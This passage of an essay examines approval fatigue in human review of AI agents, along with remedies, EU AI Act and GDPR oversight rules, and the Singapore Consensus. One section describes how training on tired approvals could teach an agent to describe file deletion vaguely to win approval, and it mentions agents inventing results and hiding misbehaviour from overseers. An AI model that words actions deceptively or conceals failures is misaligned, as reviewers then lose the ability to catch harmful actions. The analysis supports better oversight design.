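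Agent developers would have to provide most of the friction and decision design, while the organisations using the agents would have to arrange training, breaks and roles. Practising without AI is meant to preserve the skills that automation takes away, as Bainbridge argued. Several remedies fit offices better than individual programmers. For example, Mitchell and colleagues want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from the approval, but a programmer working alone is both the agent's user and its only reviewer.

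They recommend combining remedies, partly because some keep working when a person's judgment is failing. A compulsory break can help someone who is too tired to notice that they need one. Planted errors can also reveal that a reviewer is tired, but they don't fix the problem. This doesn't show how much a combination would help, and each remedy takes time that people might otherwise spend reviewing.

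Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines and that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree with the second of these, but reply that people rarely study every detail, that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can fix exhausting work schedules.

The other objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that current safety frameworks and regulations require oversight. The second point is weak, because a legal requirement doesn't show that oversight does any good. Their better argument is that agents serve users with conflicting needs, so even a very capable agent will sometimes need someone to choose. That supports asking people for preferences more than asking them to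 inspect commands.

### How approvals could teach a model the wrong lesson

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and companies often judge deployed agents by signals such as how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues argue that when those signals come from tired reviewers, a loop could form in which the model learns to produce work that is easy to approve and later reviewers look even less closely.

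Suppose an agent can describe a step that deletes shared files either plainly or as "tidying the workspace". An alert reviewer approves 60% of the plain descriptions and 40% of the vague ones, because the vague ones make her suspicious. A tired reviewer approves 90% of the plain ones and 98% of the vague ones, because nothing in the vague ones makes him stop. Training on her answers favours the plain description, while training on his favours the vague one.

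Training on reviewers' approvals can teach a model to word its requests to win approval, even if the developer doesn't intend this and the model doesn't plan it. This can happen whenever reviewers' decisions differ from those they would make after checking carefully. A reviewer who approves everything doesn't cause it, because every description then earns the same reward. The most harmful training signal comes from reviewers who still react to how a request reads but no longer check what it will do.

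Mitchell and colleagues support parts of the argument with earlier research, including findings that people tend to prefer and trust models that flatter them and that agents sometimes conceal failures by inventing results or files. They add that an agent could hide bad behaviour if it could predict what its overseer won't inspect. None of these studies follows the whole loop from tired approvals through training to worse review, so it remains a hypothesis. Its likelihood also depends on how much developers train on users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards feedback from AI models, which would weaken this loop but also give people less influence over what models learn.

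Developers could reduce the risk by checking approvals against an independent measure before training on them. For example, they could ignore approvals from periods when reviewers missed most planted errors, and give more weight to whether the finished work held up a month later. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. This idea is new, and a change in style could have harmless causes, such as users asking for shorter summaries late in the day.

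### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. According to the online guide *Article 14*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products. These rules could apply to an agent that screens job applicants, but usually not to a coding agent that deletes branches.

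The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

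- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

In remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

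An approval prompt with a "no" button gives people some power to override the system, but it does little for their understanding if it shows a command they can't read. It is less clear whether a provider would break the law if reviewers clicked out of habit, because Article 14 mainly covers what the design enables people to do and sets no minimum detection rate. A provider could argue that a careless reviewer had the opportunity to do better. A regulator could reply that people can't oversee a system effectively if its design reliably makes them careless, which seems the better reading of the Act's purpose.

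Whether human review is judged to work will depend partly on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the reviewer has heard about automation bias, has had training and has a stop button, but a person who approves everything could pass all three checks. In an experiment, the same person would oversee the system for a set time while the auditor counted the errors they caught.

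Experiments need specialists, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues therefore suggest using a checklist first, then an experiment if the checklist doesn't settle the matter. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and standards bodies were still working on the details at the time. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of it will be hard to enforce.

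### When a human decision counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Safeguards also apply, and for decisions based on contract or consent they include the right to have a human look at the case.

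Under European regulators' guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely confirms the system's output without any actual influence on the result. Human involvement has to be meaningful, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Suppose a bank's agent recommends refusing 300 loans a day, and an employee confirms them all in a seven-hour shift. She has 84 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to consider all the relevant data. Her approval rate alone wouldn't show whether the review works, since an excellent system might rarely need correcting. But if she never opens the files, or her manager has forbidden her to change the result, the bank would probably have to treat the refusals as automated despite her confirmations. That wouldn't necessarily make them illegal,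 but the bank would have to meet the conditions that apply to automated decisions.

The EDPS goes further in its 2025 report, though it says it isn't interpreting the law. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants organisations to presume that the decisions are automated and oversee them effectively.

Article 22 may change. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's proposal would turn it from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which they are allowed. It would also let companies rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the EU's data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition in principle. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance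 but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states have agreed a negotiating position, and that talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own. The proposed text refers to "solely automated" decisions, so companies would still have to work out when a person's involvement counts.

### The Singapore Consensus on approving every action

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from leading AI companies and government safety institutes, worked on the non-binding 2026 Singapore Consensus. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, humans can no longer approve each one. They report that approval of individual actions "is already showing strain", and cite the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic, which both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.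 They also cite Google DeepMind work that anticipates attackers wearing reviewers down or hiding a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

The companion report suggests reserving human decisions for defined points in the work. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review actions in groups, or use AI to help with oversight. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. It asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

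Someone who clicked through every prompt without looking would therefore not be doing what the Consensus recommends. Replacing the prompts with a few well-chosen stops wouldn't be enough either if the person approved those the same way.

Bengio and colleagues also recommend relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, so that autonomy is earned rather than given by default. This goes wrong if reviewers approved the earlier work without examining it, as does making checkpoints less frequent after each approved step. Auditing what the agent did and measuring how often the same reviewers caught planted errors would show whether their approvals were evidence of reliability.
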